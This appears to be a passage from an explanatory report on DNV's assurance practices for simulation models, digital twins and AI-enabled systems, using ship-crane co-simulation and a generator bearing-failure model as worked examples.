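DNV then assures the model itself in three links. It puts a conceptual model between reality and the finished software. The conceptual model describes what the simulation will represent and how.

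**Qualification** connects reality to the conceptual model. Before anyone writes code, a specialist uses a checklist to judge whether the conceptual model suits its purpose. If the model leaves out the ship's motion, for instance, the software will give wrong results when there are waves, even if the code has no errors. At a SEACo workshop in 2022, the partners discussed the crane's conceptual model and chose a more detailed design as a result.

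**Verification** checks the software against the conceptual model. Testers can run the program or examine it without running it. For a model built from physical laws, they often know the right answer in advance. For example, a load hanging from a fixed point on a 20-metre wire should take about 9 seconds to complete one small back-and-forth swing. If the simulated load takes 12 seconds, there is an error in the code or the settings.

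**Validation** checks the software against reality. The team might measure how far a real load swings and compare this with the simulation. Suppose the real load swings a metre further because the boom bends. The program can pass every verification test and still fail validation, because it correctly calculates the movement of a rigid boom. The team would then have to return to the concept, or restrict the model to light loads for which the bending doesn't matter.

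DNV adjusts these activities to the confidence level. Its slides don't list the tests for each level, so they don't show how much work the crane's owner saves by moving from level 3 to level 2.

### When sound parts make a wrong whole

A ship contains equipment from many suppliers, and modelling every pump and crane again for each new ship would be wasteful. RP-0513 therefore recommends reusing component models that have already passed assurance. Eisinger and colleagues add that suppliers may refuse to reveal how their models work, because the details are valuable intellectual property. An assessor should then normally test a model's visible behaviour, although for critical functions an independent third party may have to examine its inner workings.

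Engineers can combine such closed models by co-simulation, in which the models run side by side and exchange values at intervals. Sound models of a ship and its crane can still give a wrong result together, for example if they use different coordinate systems. If upwards is positive in one model and negative in the other, a wave that lifts the ship by a metre will lower the crane by a metre. Both models also need to use the same wind and waves.

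The physical connection is harder to fix. A heavy crane and the moving ship push on each other, but SINTEF found that the standard models of both take a force as input and return a motion, so neither provides the force that the other needs. One solution is to put an imaginary damped spring between them, which turns the difference in their motions into a force. If the spring is too soft, the simulated crane moves around on the deck, but a very stiff spring can make the simulation slow or unstable.

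The researchers tried the spring, a filter and a controller on a simplified version with two masses, and compared the results with those of a single combined model. They put a further method on hold because it needed too much information about the inside of each model. Keeping models closed persuades suppliers to take part, but it also rules out some ways of connecting their models correctly.

Even exchanging values more often, the usual remedy, can fail. *Status Report 4* (Skjong, Reite and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which two values should have stayed equal. An algorithm that switched to shorter intervals gave a less correct result than one with fixed intervals, because the abrupt switch "froze in" errors from early in the run. Testing the components separately would not have revealed this problem.

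### DNV's work on the problem

DNV leads SEACo's work on testing and verification, which starts from RP-0513. In *Status Report 1*, Skjong, Reite and colleagues (2022) planned a risk analysis of unnoticed coupling problems and of the errors that complicated solutions might introduce. An imaginary spring, for example, could be modelled wrongly, and no real spring exists to compare it with.

DNV's *Accuracy and assurance of co-simulations in marine lifting operations*, the summary of its 2025 conference talk, describes a method that uses energy to detect coupling errors. Suppose the crane model pushes the ship with 100 kilonewtons at half a metre per second, which transfers 50 kilowatts. If the ship model is still using an old value of 90 kilonewtons, it receives only 45 kilowatts. The delay alone causes the 5-kilowatt difference, and the method adjusts the intervals between exchanges to keep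 such errors small. It needs only the values that the models exchange, so suppliers can keep their models closed. But it can't detect a poor concept, because energy can balance even if the simulation represents the wrong crane.

DNV also planned two additions to RP-0513: a checklist for recognising these coupling problems and a list of tests to confirm that a team has dealt with them. *Status Report 5* (Skjong, Reite and colleagues, 2024) describes both as still planned in October 2024. The crane model was working by then, but tests on a moving ship were behind schedule. Without the checklist and the list of tests, a company that followed the 2021 text could assure each component and still have to work out for itself how to check some of the connections.

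The effort that assurance takes is another open problem. In a 2022 conference talk, Eisinger asked whether the assurance of simulation models was "just another time thief". The 2024 report says efficient assurance is hard to achieve in practice, and DNV wrote in its 2025 summary that sufficiently efficient and practical methods were "currently lacking". The 2025 paper by Eisinger and colleagues is a position paper with only partial examples, and it doesn't measure how much effort RP-0513 takes or how many errors it prevents. The crane trial could provide such figures, but SEACo's reports up to October 2024 mostly describe the models and tools that DNV built for it.

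## 2023 to 2026: the revised documents and what passed into RP-0671

On 31 October 2023, DNV (2023) announced nine new or updated recommended practices for industrial AI. They covered data, sensors, algorithms and digital twins, which the company called the building blocks of AI. The centrepiece was RP-0671, a practice for whole systems that contain AI. The announcement doesn't list the nine titles.

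One reason was the EU AI Act, which was then close to adoption. DNV's research director, Frank Børre Pedersen, wrote in *How to trust systems with AI inside* (January 2023) that the draft law set requirements for high-risk AI without explaining how a company should show that it met them. DNV wanted to provide that explanation.

A DNV recommended practice can help a company collect evidence of compliance with the EU AI Act, but following it doesn't establish that the company complies. Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, which summarises RP-0671, notes that the document gives no legal advice. *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a DNV report for Norway's offshore safety regulator, explains that the Act presumes compliance when companies follow certain official European standards. RP-0671 is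 not one of those standards. DNV also advertises that RP-0671 is in the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* published by DSIT, a British government department, but the portfolio states that including a case study doesn't mean the government endorses it.

DNV's other reason was how quickly AI systems can change. Its certificates normally last three to five years, and it argued that every new data point could invalidate a certificate for an AI system. If the generator's owner retrains the bearing model every week, a five-year certificate would have to cover about 260 versions. The argument is weaker for a model that its owner trains only once, since new readings don't change it.

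### The older documents after 2023

DNV revised two of its four early practices in October 2023 and left one as it was. The status of RP-0510 is unclear.

| Document | Latest known edition | Title | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP-0497 | October 2023 | Assurance of data quality management | 55, up from 43 |
| RP-0510 | 2020, or an unconfirmed update | Possibly "Assurance of data driven applications" | Not public |
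| RP-A204 | October 2023 | Assurance of digital twins | 147, up from 87 |
| RP-0513 | June 2021 | Assurance of simulation models | 97 |

The 2023 edition of DNV's RP-0497, *Assurance of data quality management*, keeps the three parts of the first edition. Its scope statement now refers to an organisation's "capabilities" instead of its "maturity". The document still does not explain how to check data in each context, so Oil IT Journal's complaint about abstraction also applies to this edition.

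RP-A204 changed more. *Assurance of digital twins* (2023) adds the integration and deployment of digital twins to the topics of the 2020 edition and drops "qualification" from the title. DNV had issued its statement on Cognite's platform six months earlier, so a buyer who relies on that statement should ask whether anyone has checked the platform against the new edition.

DNV promised an update to RP-0510 "in the beginning of 2024" that would concentrate on applications of classical AI, and the promise was still on its web page in September 2026. In December 2024, Markussen and colleagues listed the document under a new title that fits the promised contents. DNV may have published the update without revising its web page, or they may have used a planned title. A contract that cites RP-0510 should name the edition.

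In October 2023, DNV also published a new practice, RP-0665, on machine learning applications. According to DNV's *AI training course*, the practice grades applications by complexity and sets requirements for the organisation, the development process and the application's features, which include performance, robustness, privacy, fairness and human oversight. RP-0665 overlaps with RP-0510, which also covers models fitted to data, and DNV doesn't explain in its public descriptions which of the two a company should use for an ordinary predictive model.

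### How RP-0671 works

DNV's RP-0671, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems*, is dated 1 September 2023 and is 73 pages long. It describes how to develop requirements for a particular system and show that the system meets them throughout its life. An AI-enabled system is any system that contains or relies on at least one AI component. For the generator, the AI component is the program that predicts bearing failures. The system also includes the sensor, the data link, the engineers and the generator itself.

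Operations Engineer lists the six principles behind the document. The generator examples are illustrations.

| Principle | Purpose | On the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder focus | Find out who has an interest in the system and what matters to them | Ask the engineers and the people who depend on the power |
| Evidence-based argumentation | Structure and present what people know about the system | Attach test results to each claim |
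| Systems approach | Find behaviour that emerges when the parts work together | Check whether engineers inspect less carefully once they have the model |
| Risk-based approach | Direct the work to uncertainties that could affect stakeholders | Study rare failures more than normal running |
| Modularity | Divide a complex system and its argument into manageable parts | Let the sensor's supplier assure the sensor |
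| Lifecycle perspective | Protect stakeholders' interests from start to finish | Test again after retraining |

The team then builds an assurance argument, which RP-0671 describes as "consisting of claims [...] substantiated by evidence" (quoted in McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025, *A modular risk concept for complex systems*). According to Pedersen, the team first validates the claims with the stakeholders to remove irrelevant or unjust ones, then collects evidence to verify the rest.

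Suppose the main claim is that engineers will stop the generator before the bearing fails. It depends on three smaller claims:

- The sensor feed delivers enough good readings. The evidence is a count of readings and a calibration record.
- The model recognises an approaching failure. The evidence is its performance on failures that the developers kept back for testing.
- The engineers respond in time. The evidence is a series of drills.

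The argument also includes the assumption that the bearing is of the type the model was trained on. If technicians fit another type, the second claim is no longer supported, and neither is the main claim that depends on it, but the evidence about the sensor is still valid.

RP-0671 also gives guidance on calculating how uncertainty about the parts affects claims about the whole. If the three smaller claims are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. The document separately covers the strength of the knowledge behind such figures. An estimate of 95% based on 20 drills deserves less trust than the same estimate based on 2,000.

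Markussen and colleagues point out, though, that nobody can test software exhaustively, so even a perfect test record doesn't prove that the software has no dangerous faults. They recommend independent barriers that can detect an unsafe condition without the AI. The temperature switch that stops the generator directly would be such a barrier. A manual override wouldn't be independent if it ran on the same computer as the AI.

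### Three kinds of evidence for inheritance

The evidence that RP-0671 grew out of the four early practices is patchy. According to GlobalSpec, RP-0671 cites RP-0510 and RP-0665. A separate GlobalSpec record shows that RP-0665 cites RP-0497 and RP-A204. The catalogue's entry for RP-0671 has no visible reference list, so RP-0671 may also cite the other three early practices directly, but this is unconfirmed.

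| Document | Does RP-0671 cite it? | Does DNV present them together? | Similar idea in RP-0671 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP-0497 | Indirectly, through RP-0665 | Yes, for data | Separate validation and verification |
| RP-0510 | Yes | Yes, for algorithms | Checks after release |
| RP-A204 | Indirectly, through RP-0665 | Yes, for digital twins | Continuous checks |
| RP-0513 | Unknown | Yes, for simulation models | Effort based on uncertainty and harm; assured components |

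A citation is the strongest of these, but it doesn't show how much DNV took from the cited document. RP-0671 came out before the promised update of RP-0510, so it presumably cites the 2020 text, perhaps only for one definition or as further reading. DNV presents the documents as a set, which shows that it expects companies to use them together. In the generator argument, for example, a company could use RP-0497 for the evidence about the readings and RP-0510 for the evidence about the model.

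The clearest evidence of what RP-0671 drew on points to Safety 4.0 rather than the early practices. Markussen and colleagues write that DNV used the results of Safety 4.0, a joint project on introducing new subsea technology safely, in preparing RP-0671. The project involved four oil companies, three suppliers, two Norwegian universities and DNV. It wasn't designed with AI in mind, but its reports put more emphasis on whole systems and software risk than DNV's older method for qualifying technology did. In DNV's 2023 research review, a page also titled *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* credits the company's research department with RP-0671 and calls it "a new assurance process", which counts somewhat against reading it as an enlarged edition of the early practices.

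### Testing the resemblances

The documents resemble each other most in how they treat risk. Like RP-0513's confidence levels, RP-0671's risk-based approach depends on both uncertainty and possible harm. This shared view of risk isn't unique to DNV. In *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, a talk on RP-0671, DNV scientist Hafver (2025) takes his definition of risk, "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", from the international standard ISO 31000.

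The levels themselves do not seem to have passed into RP-0671. Neither Hafver's slides nor Operations Engineer's summary mentions any. McGeorge and Glomsrud, who also work at DNV, reject preset levels in their extension of RP-0671. Safety standards commonly use such levels to prescribe how rigorous the checks must be. McGeorge and Glomsrud argue that technology now changes too fast for past experience to justify these prescriptions, so they assess the rigour of each argument directly.

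That conflicts with the approach in RP-0513. If a crane model needs level 3, the buyer and supplier can write that into the contract before work starts. A direct assessment could suit an unusual crane better, but the supplier would find it harder to know in advance how much evidence is enough.

Modular assurance in RP-0671 also resembles RP-0513's reuse of assured component models. Each company assures its own part of a system and produces an assurance module. Hafver explains that assurance contracts keep the modules consistent with each other.

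McGeorge and Glomsrud first tried to build a single argument that an autonomous ferry would navigate safely, but it needed too many claims with too many dependencies. Several companies also shared responsibility for the system and might not want to reveal all their details to each other. McGeorge and Glomsrud therefore gave each component a contract stating what it guarantees and what it assumes about everything else.

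For example, one component guarantees data on the position and movement of obstacles, and another plans the ferry's course, assuming it receives data on all of them. An assessor can ask whether the first component could break its guarantee even if all its own assumptions hold, and then examine the connection between the two components. If the first component tracks a kayak correctly but the network loses the message, the guarantee holds but the planner's assumption fails.

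RP-0513's design contract contains similar information, with its accuracy requirement as a guarantee and its valid input range as an assumption. Such a contract could probably go into an assurance module with little change. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024), an earlier DNV paper, cites both RP-0513 and RP-0671. But McGeorge and Glomsrud trace the method to software engineering, so the similarity may come from there. The purposes also differ, since reuse saves work on the next ship, while modules mainly help several companies work on the same system.

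Continuous assurance has the clearest precedent in the earlier practices. RP-A204's quality indicator combines continuous checks with periodic assessments, and RP-0510 covers monitoring after release. In its 2023 announcement, DNV went further and called for assurance continuously, or at least as often as the system changes. A quality indicator warns the generator's engineers that today's prediction may be wrong. After a weekly retraining, they must also check whether last week's test results still support their claims, because those tests were run on a different version of the model.

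Software teams usually rerun old tests after a change to check that the results are the same. This is harder with some AI systems, which, as Markussen and colleagues note, can give different results even when nothing has changed. A team testing such a system would need to run each test many times and compare error rates, which could take a long time for a model it retrains every week.

### The missing organisation

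RP-0671 explicitly excludes the assurance of organisations, including their management systems and work processes. Such assurance is a central task in three of the four early practices (RP-0497, RP-A204 and RP-0513).

The exclusion keeps RP-0671 focused on the system, but it fits awkwardly with continuous assurance. Nobody can test next month's version of the bearing model today. The best available grounds for trusting it are facts about the organisation, namely that its developers test every release properly, keep good records and withdraw a bad version quickly.

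A company can use other documents to fill this gap. RP-0665 includes guidance and requirements on organisational maturity, so DNV moved this work rather than dropping it. Markussen and colleagues also describe ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that companies can be certified to. But a buyer can't infer from a supplier's use of RP-0671 alone that anyone has examined the supplier.

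### Conflicting interests, ethics and emergent behaviour

The early practices mostly judge a tool by whether it serves its user's purpose. RP-0671 also considers bystanders and others the system affects. Their interests can conflict, and Hafver gives accuracy and privacy as an example. If cameras in the engine room helped the model predict failures, the owner would gain accuracy but the crew would lose privacy. The assurance process is meant to give the parties a basis for agreeing on a trade-off, but the public descriptions contain no rule for what happens if they can't agree.

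RP-0671 uses five ethical principles to represent society's values: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. Nothing in the public descriptions of the early practices matches this list. A bearing model may raise few ethical questions, but RP-0671 is also meant for systems such as medical devices, where a model that works badly for one group of patients would be unjust even if its average accuracy were high.

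RP-0671 also treats human control more subtly than the scales for digital twins and simulation models do. Under the American Bureau of Shipping's method, for example, a model is less critical if it only informs people than if it decides by itself. RP-0671 considers an AI component's authority and autonomy too, but according to Operations Engineer's summary, reducing either doesn't always reduce risk. If the bearing can fail within two seconds of the first sign, an engineer who must approve every shutdown will be too slow.

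Behaviour that emerges only in the whole system is the least novel of the new concerns. The SEACo project found that sound models of a ship and a crane can give wrong results when combined, and Safety 4.0 had already taken a systems view of subsea equipment. RP-0671 extends the idea to people and society. McGeorge and Glomsrud use the example of robotaxis that obstruct emergency services. A robotaxi could protect its passengers and everyone nearby but still cause a death elsewhere in the city by delaying an ambulance. To find that risk, an assessor has to examine the city's emergency response as well as the car.

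### The older documents in 2025 and 2026

In his November 2025 talk, Hafver presented RP-0671 as a set of requirements for the assurance process, which produces requirements for the AI components and the evidence. He matched each difficulty with a remedy, such as frequent updates for systems that change and modularity for divided responsibilities. His slides don't mention any of the four early practices.

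The same is true of DNV's (2026) announcement of 25 March 2026, which presented a position paper. The announcement lists four foundations for trustworthy AI: a model of the whole system, a modular treatment of risk, arguments that link claims to evidence, and continuous assurance. All four appeared in some form in the 2023 announcement. Christian Agrell, who directs DNV's AI assurance programme, said that creating trustworthy AI "does not require us to start from zero", but he credited modern assurance and risk science in general. The announcement names only one practice, RP-0671.

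DNV's position paper, *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, does address how to keep assurance up to date. It argues that existing methods can manage AI's risks only if companies combine them with working methods such as MLOps, the routine by which software teams test, release and monitor machine learning models. For the generator, the release system could run the agreed tests after each retraining and block any version that failed. The paper also covers governance alongside the AI component, the system and its surroundings, which restores some of what RP-0671 leaves out.

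The early practices remain in use at a more technical level. On its web page for RP-0671, DNV still recommends its practices on data, sensors, algorithms and digital twins for the parts of an AI system. In its 2025 talk on joining ship and crane models, DNV still adjusted its checks to the confidence level under RP-0513. Continuous assurance also needs new evidence, much of which comes from the kind of data checks that RP-0497 introduced.

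*Digital trust for physical and digital assets* (Karl John Pedersen, 2024) describes an independent DNV service for monitoring data, computer models, AI and digital twins. In Pedersen's example, the service checks sensor readings for outliers, noise and drift, and turns the results into quality indicators. If the generator's temperature sensor drifted upwards by a degree a month, the team could learn from such a check, long before the next formal assessment, that the evidence behind its first claim had weakened.

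DNV is also looking for industrial cases. On 19 March 2026, it hosted the first working session for a Norwegian regulatory sandbox, where companies can test high-risk AI with regulatory guidance (DNV, 2026). The companies proposed uses including autonomous navigation and predictive maintenance, the same kinds of task as in the ferry and generator cases.
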